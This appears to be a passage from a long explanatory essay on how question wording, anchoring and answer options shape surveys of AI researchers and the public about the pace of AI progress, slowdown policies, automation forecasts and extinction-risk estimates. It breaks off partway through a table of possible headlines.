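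These interviews can't show how common such views are among AI researchers, because Struckman and Kupiec approached only people who had signed the letter, gave extra attention to those connected with MIT, and heard back from about a quarter. The interviews do show that some people who want AI to slow down don't support the best-known policy for slowing it, since several interviewees held this view. Counting signatures can also exaggerate support for a policy, since the letter's total includes both Baeza-Yates and Vardi.

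The signatories disagreed just as much about what a good policy would be. Perilli wanted outsiders to be able to examine companies' training data, but he didn't want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing. The reinforcement learning researcher Andrew Barto wanted strong rules for industry that didn't restrict research. James Koppel, who worried most about human extinction, thought nobody could safely develop systems more powerful than GPT-4. All three could have answered "somewhat slower" or "much slower" in the ESPAI a few months later.

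A treaty would raise further disagreements, such as when it should end. Finke considers a fixed time limit, but companies could spend the waiting period preparing to race as soon as it expired. The treaty could instead last until a council of experts declares AI safe enough, but governments might not trust the council or share its priorities. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for continuing, with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. Someone who supports slowing down could reasonably reject any of these options.

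The problems so far all suggest that support for a given policy is lower than 35%. But assuming that nobody else would support it tends to make the estimate too low. The July 2026 letter from employees of AI companies asked the US for tools to slow AI down if needed (Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). A researcher who is happy with the current speed could sign that letter. Some people who chose "current speed" might also support a slowdown policy to stop AI from accelerating further.

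If s is the share of respondents who prefer slower progress, k the share of those people who support the policy, and j the share of everyone else who supports it, then

support for the policy = s × k + (1 − s) × j

The argument from 35% to 35% works only if k is 1 and j is 0, meaning that everyone who prefers slower progress supports the policy and nobody else does. If half of those who prefer slower progress and a tenth of everyone else support a policy, total support is 24%. For a milder policy, the shares might be 80% and 40%, which would put total support at 54%. These numbers are invented, but the published pace answers don't rule them out. The pace answers would still be of some use, because k is probably larger than j for most slowdown policies. But to measure k and j, a surveyor has to describe the policy to respondents and ask whether they support it.

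### From "faster" to opposing regulation

An opponent of regulation could make the same kind of argument using the 38% in the ESPAI who preferred faster progress. The argument would work only if these people believed that regulation slows AI and cared more about the lost speed than about the protection regulation offers. Many might, but there are good reasons to expect exceptions.

Regulation doesn't have to slow a technology down. Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist who signed the pause letter, argued that regulation had made aviation both innovative and safe. Vardi thought safety rules could help the market by creating trust. Both men were worried about the speed of AI, but someone who wants AI to reach hospitals sooner could use the same argument.

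The published results imply that some experts favor both faster progress and safety measures. In the ESPAI, 38.4% supported faster progress and 70% supported more safety research, so at least 8% must have supported both, if both figures hold for the same population. More safety research is not regulation, but the UCL survey asked about something closer to it. Two-thirds of its respondents agreed that the creators of AI systems should be held responsible for their real-world impacts, and only about four in ten objected to developing AI as quickly as possible, so at least a quarter wanted accountability and didn't object to maximum speed. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a Pew survey of 1,013 AI experts, who were more optimistic about AI than the public but, like the public, wanted more regulation.

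Still, some rules clearly do take time to follow. Altman said that safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) and monitoring have significant costs. People who want faster progress are therefore probably less keen on such rules than others. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, for example, criticised the push to slow down and said that no new laws were needed.

Mark Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown, but he also wrote that every lab has a responsibility "to move at the pace required to train its models safely". A pollster who asked him whether he supports a coordinated slowdown would record a "no". He could still prefer a slower pace than the current one, if he thinks safe training requires it.

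## Framing: when a change of words changes the answer

If one pollster asks whether the world should slow AI down and another asks whether the United States should, the answers will probably differ because the questions are about different things. The answers are harder to interpret when the pollsters ask the same thing in different words.

One way to check whether two questions differ only in wording is to ask whether a well-informed, consistent person could answer them differently. "Should AI advance at half its present speed?" and "Should AI take twice as long to make the same progress?" describe the same future, so such a person would give both the same answer. If the percentage of researchers who say yes differs between the two, the wording caused the difference, and neither percentage is a better measure of their opinion.

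Other wordings propose the same speed but bring different considerations to mind. For example, a survey could ask "Should AI slow down, to leave more time for safety tests?" or "Should AI slow down, even if that delays new medicines?" If the answers differ, people may simply have gone along with whatever the pollster mentioned. But some respondents may have forgotten about the medicines until the question mentioned them, and might keep their new answer after weighing both points. In that case, each percentage accurately describes what people think when reminded of only one of the two considerations.

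### Two classic experiments

In 1940, the American pollster Elmo Roper put two versions of a question to comparable samples of the public. Donald Rugg reported the results in *Experiments in Wording Questions* (1941). Among those with an opinion, 75% said no when asked whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, but only 54% said yes when asked whether it should forbid them. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in 1974 and described it in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). This time 44% would not allow the speeches and 28% would forbid them.

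Whether a country forbids a speech or doesn't allow it, the speaker can't give it. But "forbid" can suggest a new law with penalties, while "not allow" can suggest only withholding permission, which may well be why people avoid the harsher word. Pollsters choose between similar verbs when they ask about AI. If the pattern carries over, more people would say that governments should not allow companies to train more powerful models than would say that governments should forbid it.

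Both wordings did show a similar trend. Between 1940 and 1974, support for silencing the speakers fell by 26 points in the "forbid" version and 31 points in the "allow" version, so a pollster who had used either one throughout would have noticed the change.

Roper's respondents were members of the public, and experts might be harder to sway. Barbara McNeil and colleagues tested this in *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies* (1982). They asked patients, physicians and graduate students to imagine having lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. Some people read survival figures. Of 100 patients who have surgery, 90 live through the treatment, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five years. With radiation, the figures are 100, 77 and 22. Others read the same figures stated as deaths, with 10 surgery patients and no radiation patients dying during treatment.

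Among physicians, 16% chose radiation after reading about survival and 50% after reading about deaths. Among patients, the figures were 22% and 40%. The effect was 34 points for physicians and 18 for patients, but with only 60 to 87 people in each of these groups, the difference between the two effects could be chance. Medical training didn't prevent the effect, even though the physicians could have converted one set of figures into the other by subtracting from 100. They were also answering a question within their own profession, whereas AI researchers asked about the best global pace of AI are partly answering a question about politics and economics.

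### Every task or every occupation

The largest effect of this kind among AI researchers comes from the ESPAI's forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply. They told both groups to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider only feasibility, not adoption.

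The 1,714 answers about tasks put even odds at 2047. The 774 answers about occupations put them at 2116.

These two events differ slightly, but the difference should move the dates in the opposite direction. If machines can do every task, they can do the tasks that make up any job, so full automation of labor can't come later than high-level machine intelligence. It could come earlier if some tasks belong to no occupation. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) noted that respondents had reversed this order. They did so again in 2022 and 2023, and the gap between the two dates was at least 69 years in all three surveys.

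The definition covers "every task", which includes running a class. So although a teacher who is worse than a machine at marking, explaining and planning lessons might still be better at running a class, this doesn't show that an occupation is more than a list of tasks.

The two groups of respondents also received different instructions. Only those asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Without that assumption, a respondent who expects a war or an economic collapse could reasonably give a later date. But this probably explains little of the gap. In 2016, the median estimate of the chance of automation within 20 years was 10% for all tasks and 0.01% for all occupations. Even if a disruption would prevent automation entirely, the typical respondent would have to think one 99.9% likely within 20 years for the instruction alone to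 explain the difference.

The respondents asked about occupations had also just estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated, and estimated a date for that too. In 2016, the median estimate for this last occupation was 100 years away. Someone who has just estimated 100 years for one job can hardly estimate 40 years for all of them, and the median for all occupations was 90 years. Respondents asked directly about all tasks had named no such job, and their median was 40 years. In 2023, respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, the category closest to their own work.

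This fits Zaller and Feldman's account, in which people answer from whatever reasons they have recently considered. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, and suggest two further possible explanations. Respondents may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or they may have answered about when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instruction.

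AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, but the versions differ in their definitions, the jobs that come first and the instruction about science, so the experiment can't show how much each difference contributed. To separate the three effects, a surveyor would need eight versions, one for each combination.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts ran a cleaner experiment, comparing answers given as years with answers given as probabilities. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until high-level machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The other half gave the chance that it would exist within 10, 20 and (usually) 50 years. These are two ways of describing the same belief, so someone who answers 20 years for a 50% chance should also answer 50% for the chance within 20 years.

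Researchers did not answer so consistently. In 2016, those who gave years forecast a 50% chance within 40 years, while those who gave probabilities put the chance within 40 years at only 30%. The 2023 forecasts differed in the same direction, at 17 years for those who gave years and 34 for those who gave probabilities. Respondents who gave probabilities forecast later dates for almost everything in the 2016 survey, and AI Impacts had seen the same pattern when it tested the questions on online workers. The years printed in the question may have acted as anchors. Whatever the cause, the effect appeared even among people who work with probabilities professionally.

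The published date of 2047 combines answers from the two formats. It would have been about 2040 if AI Impacts had asked everyone for years, as most earlier surveys had done, and about 2057 if it had asked everyone for probabilities. This difference of about 17 years is larger than the 13-year change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which received a great deal of attention.

The change between surveys is still evidence. Grace and colleagues compared the two years using only respondents who answered in the same format, and the forecasts had moved about 12 years closer, with a 95% range of roughly 8 to 17 years. As with the speeches against democracy, the answers depended on the wording, but a surveyor who kept the wording fixed could still measure how they changed over time.

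### Three versions of the extinction question

By comparison, researchers' answers about human extinction seem stable. Near the end of the 2023 survey, AI Impacts gave each respondent one of three versions of a question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
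|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Grace and colleagues describe these answers as mostly consistent. AI Impacts concludes from them that the median researcher sees at least a 5% chance of such an outcome. This holds for every version, so the description is fair for that conclusion.

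Other conclusions depend more on which version of the question researchers were asked. A journalist could write that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, or that four in ten do. The difference between 51% and 41% is about twice what chance would usually produce with groups of this size.

The second version also contains an inconsistency like the one between tasks and occupations. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could lead to extinction; people could also deliberately use it to make a weapon. The probability of extinction from loss of control therefore can't be higher than the probability of extinction from AI advances in general, but the mean answer was 3.2 points higher. Chance alone would usually produce a difference of no more than 2.3 points, and the 2022 survey found a difference in the same direction. Naming a cause probably helps people imagine how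 the disaster would happen, which makes it seem more likely. Some respondents may also have misread the question as asking what would happen *if* humans could not control AI.

The 100-year limit had the effect that logic requires, lowering the mean from 16.2% to 14.4%, although a difference that small could be chance.

The medians overstate some differences between the versions and understate others. People like round numbers, so many answers were exactly 5% or exactly 10%. As a result, the median can stay at 5% when many respondents change their answers, or double when only a few do. It was 5% when 47% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 10% when 51% did, because the middle respondent was then in the upper group. That four-point difference could be due to chance.

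Almost all respondents also answered a question that mentioned extinction only as an example. They assumed that high-level machine intelligence would exist and divided 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for the worst outcome was 9%, much lower than in any of the three direct versions, even though "extremely bad" covers more than extinction. The same people answered both kinds of question, and the two differed in several ways, so this wasn't a split-ballot experiment. But dividing the total among five outcomes may have encouraged people to give each one less.

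### Why some answers move more than others

The forecasts for automation differ by decades, and the median probabilities of extinction differ by five percentage points. Part of this contrast comes from the units, because 34 years is twice 17 just as 10% is twice 5%.

Dates can also magnify small differences in belief. The forecast for the automation of all occupations rises from a 10% chance by 2037 to a 50% chance by 2116, or about half a percentage point a year. If respondents were five points less confident throughout, the 50% date would be about ten years later. The forecast for all tasks rises from 10% by 2027 to 50% by 2047, so the same drop in confidence would delay its 50% date by only two or three years. The two forecasts are also much closer at the 10% level, where they are ten years apart.

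The changes to the surveys also differed in size. AI Impacts changed only a phrase in the extinction question. For the automation dates, it changed either the whole form of the answer or the preceding series of questions. The smallest change, the added example of AI safety research, produced the smallest effect, moving the average answer by 0.03 standard deviations. Given this result and the 1,329 respondents, a true effect larger than about 0.14 standard deviations is unlikely. Respondents had already read four examples and a definition, so one more example gave them little new to consider.

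By these standards, the pace question should be sensitive to some changes in wording and not others. Respondents choose from five speeds, which doesn't magnify small differences the way asking for dates does. Replacing "global AI progress" with "AI progress worldwide" would probably change very little. But most researchers can think of both very good and very bad outcomes from AI, and a version that described one of them would bring some reasons to mind and not others. "Most optimistic for humanity's future" already directs respondents to think about the whole species and the long term. More of them might well favour going faster if asked which speed would be best for science, or for patients.

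### What respondents saw before the pace question

Earlier questions can also affect which reasons come to mind. AI Impacts reports that half of the respondents answered a question about everyday risks before the survey had mentioned extinction. They rated how much concern each of 11 troubling scenarios deserved, including misinformation, inequality and authoritarian control. The survey had no matching list of benefits. A question on the third page used extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome and "rapid growth in human flourishing" as an example of an extremely good one. The direct question about extinction came at the end.

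Anyone who reached the pace question after these pages had therefore recently thought about both extremes. Those who had also rated the scenarios had just considered 11 ways for AI to go wrong. Rating them could have increased support for slowing down, just as asking about American reporters in Russia increased support for admitting communist reporters. It could also have had no effect, if researchers were already familiar with all 11.

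The design of the ESPAI may allow a test of whether rating scenarios changes the pace respondents say they prefer. AI Impacts chose at random which questions each respondent received, and each random choice was independent of the others, except for the format of the forecasts. It has also published the anonymised answers and a map of the routes through the survey. If the scenarios came before the pace question on some routes, anyone could compare the preferred pace of respondents who had rated them with that of respondents who had not. This would be a split-ballot experiment, although AI Impacts did not plan it as one.

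The forecast formats offer another way to test whether writing down an early date makes people want to slow AI down. Respondents who gave years predicted high-level machine intelligence much sooner than those who gave probabilities. If the effect is real and the forecasts came before the question about speed, the respondents who gave years should have chosen slower speeds.

The weakness of both tests is their small number of respondents. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 675 responses to the pace question. Excluding the 29 people who answered "other" leaves 646. That total matches all five published percentages if 31 people chose "much slower", 193 "somewhat slower", 174 "current speed", 147 "somewhat faster" and 101 "much faster". Splitting these respondents in half would leave only about 323 people on each side of a comparison.

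### Wording experiments on slowing AI

None of the surveys of researchers discussed so far has a reported split-ballot experiment on preferred pace, so the size of any wording effect is unknown and has to be estimated from experiments on other subjects.

The polls of the public discussed so far don't show how wording alone changes answers. AP-NORC and Pew used similar questions in separate surveys, and the Future of Life Institute asked about two different policies instead of describing one policy in two ways.

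The nearest substitute is *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), which compares five recent American surveys of general attitudes to AI. All five recruited respondents at random, and in each, more answers were negative than positive. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. In Quinnipiac University's poll, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected the reverse.

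The negative shares are almost the same, but the positive share is nearly four times as large in the Quinnipiac poll. One reason is that Pew offered a middle answer, which 37% chose. Critics of AI therefore outnumber its supporters by nearly six to one in the Pew survey, but by less than two to one in the Quinnipiac poll.

Because these are separate surveys, differences other than wording could also contribute to the gap. Quinnipiac telephoned people in March 2026, while Pew surveyed members of an online panel in June. Expecting more harm than good also differs from feeling more concerned than excited. A patient might be far more concerned than excited about surgery and still expect it to do more good than harm.

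Wording can also change within a trend. When Pew first asked its question in 2021, about twice as many people were concerned as excited. But the 2021 version began with a short definition and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs". Pew reports the two results as one trend. A shift this large probably reflects a real change in opinion, but a split-ballot experiment with the old and new wordings would have shown how much of the shift was real.

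Roser's comparison is fairly strong evidence that the public's overall attitude to AI is negative. Negative answers led by 43 points in Pew's survey and by 21 in Quinnipiac's, so a wording effect would have to be very large to reverse the result. Researchers' preferred pace is less certain, because faster progress led slower progress by only 3.7 points in the 2023 ESPAI. If a new wording moved two in every hundred respondents from "faster" to "slower", the lead would disappear.

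### How large an experiment would need to be

Suppose a surveyor randomly gives researchers one of two versions of the pace question and compares the shares who answer "slower". The power of this experiment is its chance of detecting a wording effect of a given size, if the effect exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. The smallest difference they can detect with that power is approximately

difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × √( 2p(1 − p) / n )

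where p is the share who answer "slower" and n is the number of people who receive each version. The 1.96 sets the usual standard for ruling out chance. The 0.84 makes the difference large enough that four in five such experiments would meet the standard. With p at 35% and 1,000 researchers per version:

2.8 × √( 2 × 0.35 × 0.65 / 1,000 ) = 2.8 × 0.0213 = 0.060

An experiment of this size could therefore detect a difference of about six points. The table below gives the result for other sizes.

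| Researchers per version | Smallest detectable difference | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| 323 | 10 points | Splitting the answers to the 2023 ESPAI pace question |
| 1,000 | 6 points | A new survey with 2,000 respondents |
| 1,389 | 5 points | Giving the pace question to everyone in the 2023 ESPAI |
| 2,130 | 4 points | Splitting the respondents to the UCL survey |
| 4,000 | 3 points | A new survey with 8,000 respondents |
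| 8,900 | 2 points | A new survey with 17,800 respondents |

A thousand researchers per version would be plenty to detect effects as large as those in the classic experiments, which ranged from 16 points for the speeches in 1974 to 34 points for the physicians. That would probably also be enough to detect a difference like the ten points between two of the extinction versions. But finding no detectable difference would not rule out an effect of three or four points, and an effect of that size could change which side has more support.

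Unlike a poll that estimates what all researchers think, this experiment doesn't need a representative sample to measure the effect among those who take part. If people who worry about AI are more likely to reply, random assignment spreads them across both versions, so the comparison is still fair. The effect could differ among researchers who don't reply, for example if they have thought less about the subject.

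AI Impacts or the UCL team could have run such an experiment at almost no extra cost, because they had already recruited enough people to detect an effect of four or five points. Detecting a two-point effect at the ESPAI's response rate of 15% would require inviting nearly 119,000 researchers, more than six times as many as AI Impacts reached in 2023. It would be more practical to repeat the same two versions in every edition of a survey and combine the results, as long as the wording effect stayed about the same from year to year.

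## Anchoring: reference points that pull answers

Mentioning a number can also change how people answer a survey. Suppose a pollster asks half of a group of researchers whether a pause in AI training should be longer or shorter than six months, and asks the other half whether it should be longer or shorter than ten years. She then asks everyone how many months the pause should last. If the ten-year group gives longer answers, that is anchoring, the pull of a number or other reference point on later answers.

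Both groups in this experiment answer the same final question, and only the number they see before it differs. In a framing experiment, the pollster instead describes the same thing in different words.

Anchoring changes people's answers without giving them a good reason to change, unlike useful information. If a pollster mentioned that independent safety tests take nine months, a researcher might sensibly raise her answer from six months to nine. Many numbers in surveys probably both anchor and inform, because respondents may assume that the pollster chose them for a reason.

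### Estimates by amateurs and professionals

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe spinning a wheel of fortune in front of participants to produce an obviously arbitrary number. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw a 10 and 45% among people who saw a 65. Paying participants for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

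Dividing the difference between the answers by the difference between the anchors gives a rough measure of the pull:

pull = (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 36%

A pull of 0% would mean that the anchor had no effect, and 100% that people moved as far as the anchor did.

Anchoring has replicated well for factual estimates. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Richard Klein and colleagues (2014) tested four questions, including one about the height of Mount Everest, on more than 6,000 people and found strong effects for all four. But they presented the anchors as facts, such as that a distance was longer than 1,500 miles, so participants learned a little from them.

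*Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987), by Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale, found that a house's asking price influenced estate agents almost as much as it influenced students. Agents in Tucson, Arizona, toured a house and read an information pack that included the prices of similar homes. The packs differed only in the seller's asking price and figures derived from it. Agents who saw a price of $65,900 valued the house at $67,811 on average, while those who saw $83,900 valued it at $75,190. The difference between these valuations was 41% of the difference between the asking prices, compared with 48% for students. Few agents named the asking price as one of their main considerations.

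An asking price is more informative than a wheel of fortune, since a seller may know about a leaking roof, so some of the agents' movement could have been reasonable. Later results for property professionals are mixed. Julian Diaz (1997) found no sign that an earlier valuation influenced appraisers working in a familiar area. In *How Valuers Use the Value Opinions of Others* (1997), Diaz and Andrew Hansz did find an influence on appraisers in unfamiliar areas. AI researchers may resemble that second group when a survey asks them about the best pace for the whole world.

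### How an anchor might work

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the anchor and adjust until they reach a plausible value, so they usually stop too soon. They gave school students five seconds to estimate a product, written as 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 for one group and in the opposite order for another. The students had time for only the first few steps and had to guess the rest. The median estimate was 2,250 among those who started from 8 and 512 among those who started from 1, both far below the correct answer of 40,320.

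Another explanation is selective recall. Someone asked whether the average temperature in Germany is above 20°C may think of hot summer days and still have them in mind when making their own estimate. Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack (2000) found that people recognised summer words more quickly after considering a high temperature, and winter words more quickly after considering a low one. This fits Zaller and Feldman's account of survey answers.

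The two explanations suggest different remedies. If people adjust too little, surveyors could encourage them to take more time. If people recall selectively, asking them why the anchor might be wrong should help. Mussweiler, Strack and Tim Pfeiffer tried this with car experts valuing a used car, and report in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000) that the effect became much smaller.

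### One in 20 or one in 15 million

A far larger shift appeared in a survey about human extinction. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, estimated the risks from various threats to humanity. The institute published the results in a long report the following year, which it summarised in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). Bridget Williams and the institute describe a separate public survey of college graduates, largely from the UK and US.

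The 912 graduates in that survey first gave their answers as percentages. In a follow-up survey of the same sample, FRI showed participants ten example probabilities, including the chance that a coin lands on tails (1 in 2), the lifetime chance of dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and the chance that a random newborn becomes US president (1 in 10 million). Participants then filled in the X in "1-in-X".

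| Group | Form of answer | Median chance of human extinction by 2100 | Median chance of extinction caused by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Percentage | 1% | 0.38% |
| Experts in the relevant field | Percentage | 6% | 3% |
| College graduates | Percentage | 5% | 2% |
| College graduates, follow-up | 1 in X, after ten examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The graduates' median estimate of the chance of extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, from 15,000 times the chance of dying from lightning when they answered in percentages to one-fiftieth of that chance in the follow-up.

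FRI measured this shift, but the follow-up introduced the odds format and the examples together and wasn't a split-ballot experiment, so the effect of each change is unknown. The rare events may have pulled answers towards tiny numbers. The percentage format may also have pulled the earlier answers upwards, by making people think of whole numbers between 1 and 99. A reader commenting on FRI's announcement suggested testing the rare examples with percentages, and odds with only common examples, such as a 1-in-6 roll of a die. Randomly assigning people to all four combinations of format and examples would separate the two effects.

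The examples may also have taught people how to express a small risk as a number. Many people have a vague sense that extinction is very unlikely but have never had to put a number on it. Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon argue in *A Scale Distortion Theory of Anchoring* (2012) that an anchor can change how people use a scale without changing their beliefs about what they are judging. The graduates could have been equally worried both times but had different ideas of what counted as a small number.

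Some respondents may have misunderstood the odds. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers can mistake a 1-in-700 chance for a bigger risk than a 1-in-500 chance, because 700 is the larger number. Someone who made this mistake in the follow-up could have entered a huge X to express great concern. The paper recommends giving statistics in more than one format. A surveyor could show each respondent their answer in two formats, such as "5%, or 1 in 20", and ask them to confirm it.

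The lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, said in episode #200 of the 80,000 Hours podcast that both experts and superforecasters put the chance of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000. If that is roughly right, 1 in 15 million for all causes combined is at least 600 times too low. The estimate for natural causes also shows that tournament participants could use percentages far below 1% when they had some data.

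Karger also said that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. Accuracy is hard to check because the event probably won't happen, whether a forecaster gives it a 1% chance or one in a million. Avital Morris wrote in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* (2023, with FRI) that people often treat small probabilities as zero but give them too much weight when asked to think about them. FRI planned to test asking people whether a risk is higher or lower than that of, say, a lightning strike. This closely resembles Tversky and Kahneman's procedure with the wheel, so the comparison could itself become an anchor. Randomly varying the comparison would show how much it affects answers.

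### What researchers mean by 5%

In the ESPAI, the median researcher gave a 5% or 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, depending on the version of the question. In the FRI result, a new format reduced the graduates' 5% to almost nothing, so the researchers who answered 5% may also believe the chance is much smaller.

An FRI employee, replying to comments on the announcement in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect in the tournament than among the public, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. But people who aren't persuaded by arguments can still be influenced by a question's format. Another commenter pointed out that even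 a much smaller effect would matter. If experts' estimates fell by a factor of 10,000 instead of 750,000, their 3% for extinction caused by AI would become about 1 in 330,000.

AI Impacts thinks it unlikely that researchers mean something far smaller than 5%, for several reasons:

- Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and wants to enter a whole number would naturally choose 0% or 1%, not 5%.
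- Many respondents gave 10%, 50% or other high answers. It would be odd if these were also attempts to express tiny chances, or if researchers' real estimates included many above 10% but few near 5%.
- To AI Impacts' knowledge, the extreme drop has been seen only once, and even if it is real, the answers in odds may be no more reliable.
- If examples of rare events permanently lowered people's estimates, those who had thought more about advanced AI should give lower numbers. In the ESPAI, they gave similar or somewhat higher ones.

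The argument about whole numbers is convincing against simple rounding but weaker against anchoring, because someone who wants to say "unlikely, but worth taking seriously" might choose 5% on a scale that seems to run from 0 to 100. The comparison with people who have thought more is also limited, since people who worry about AI probably spend more time thinking about it, and their worry could keep their estimates high even if thinking tends to lower them.

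The high answers are the best evidence that many researchers see more than a negligible risk, but they support the mean better than the median. In the version of the question about AI advances in general, 47% of respondents gave at least 10%. Suppose everyone who gave less than 10% really meant a chance close to zero. These people are 53% of the total, so the median would also be close to zero. But the mean would fall by at most 5.3 points (0.53 × 10), from 16.2% to about 10.9%, and 47% of respondents would still see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Anchoring that affected only the low answers could therefore overturn the published median without showing that researchers in general think the risk is negligible.

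A split-ballot experiment that asked some researchers for percentages and others for odds would settle much of this dispute. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 ESPAI, reports the closest existing evidence, a gap on every prediction question between forecasts given as years and forecasts given as probabilities. Anchoring is only one possible cause of that gap, but AI Impacts could test it by showing different respondents different years.

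### The slow scenario in LEAP

Descriptions can also serve as reference points. One question in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), FRI's repeated survey of AI experts, describes slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and develops new cures for cancer.

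Yarrow Bouchard objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) that even the slow scenario involved a great deal of progress. The question had no scenario in which AI stagnated or improved only modestly. Bouchard argued that calling substantial progress "slow" might have anchored panellists to higher expectations.

One of the LEAP report's authors replied that panellists only had to judge which scenario matched best, so "slow" also covered anything slower. More scenarios would have lengthened the survey, which can lower the quality of answers, and other LEAP questions covered a wider range of outcomes. Some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. AI agents now often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, so at least that part of the scenario no longer looks ambitious.

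A scenario can be a reasonable forecast and still act as an anchor. Bouchard was right that nobody can measure the effect from a single version of the question. Replacing the slow scenario wouldn't be a clean test either, because which scenario panellists choose as the best match depends on the alternatives. A better experiment would show different groups of panellists different sets of scenarios and then ask everyone the same question, such as when household robots will become common. The LEAP author said FRI was testing for framing effects within the panel.

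The LEAP question also had a problem unrelated to anchoring. FRI asked panellists what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. FRI first reported the average answer for the rapid scenario as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Bouchard compared this to confusing a candidate's share of the vote with their chance of winning. A forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may think that candidate is almost certain to win.

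Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress has probability q. She expects a share a of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and a share b to choose it if it doesn't. If she reports the average share she expects, then

predicted share = q × a + (1 − q) × b

If a is 90% and b is 10%, a predicted share of 23% means she sees a 16% chance of rapid progress. If b is 20% instead, the same answer means a 4% chance. FRI would also need to ask her for a and b to recover her probability from her answer.

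FRI had asked about the panel's future choice so it could later check the forecasts and reward accurate ones. After Bouchard and the blogger titotal pressed the point, FRI corrected the report by early December 2025. The report now describes the 23% as the share of panellists who will choose the rapid scenario, and FRI made the same change in its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

### Anchors in questions about pace

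In the 2023 ESPAI question about preferred pace, "current speed" was a reference point too. If researchers start from the current speed and adjust too little, too many of them will choose it or one of the answers beside it. About 80% chose one of these three answers, but they may simply have had moderate opinions. Adjusting too little would make strong preferences for slower or faster progress look less common than they are, so it wouldn't necessarily favour either side. The current speed can also change between surveys, which is a separate problem.

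A question about a pause introduces a more specific reference point. If 60% of researchers support a six-month pause and 20% support a ten-year one, most of the difference probably reflects their opinions of two different policies. Anchoring would show up in the answers to a later question put to everyone, such as how long a pause should last. The two anchors are 114 months apart. If the effect were 36% to 41% of that gap, as in the experiments with the wheel and the estate agents, the average answers would differ by three to four years.

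That calculation probably overstates the effect. Ten years is an extreme anchor compared with the asking prices the agents saw, and researchers might largely ignore it. The experiments also concerned estimates of facts or market values, while the length of a pause is partly a matter of preference. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec found that students offered more for ordinary products when the last two digits of their social security number were high. But Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the procedure in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012) and found only very weak effects.

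When the answers are words, an extreme proposal might push people the other way. A researcher who has just considered a ten-year halt may find "somewhat slower" mild and choose it more readily, while one who has just considered a six-month pause may feel that the same answer goes further than she wants. Both effects are guesses. A surveyor could test them by asking a random half of respondents about their preferred pace before mentioning any pause, and the other half afterwards.

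## Response options: middle categories, agree–disagree scales and open questions

The answer options can change a survey's result even when the question stays the same. In the 2023 ESPAI, "current speed" was one of five possible answers about pace, and 27% of respondents chose it. If AI Impacts had left it out, those people would have had to choose a slower or faster pace, choose "other" or skip the question. Even with no change in opinion, support for both slower and faster progress would probably have gone up.

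### Six headlines from one set of answers

Of the 646 people who chose one of the five speeds in the 2023 ESPAI, about 224 wanted slower progress, 174 the current speed and 248 faster progress. A journalist could group them in at least six ways:

| Possible headline | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A third of AI researchers want slower progress | Both "slower" answers | 34.7% |
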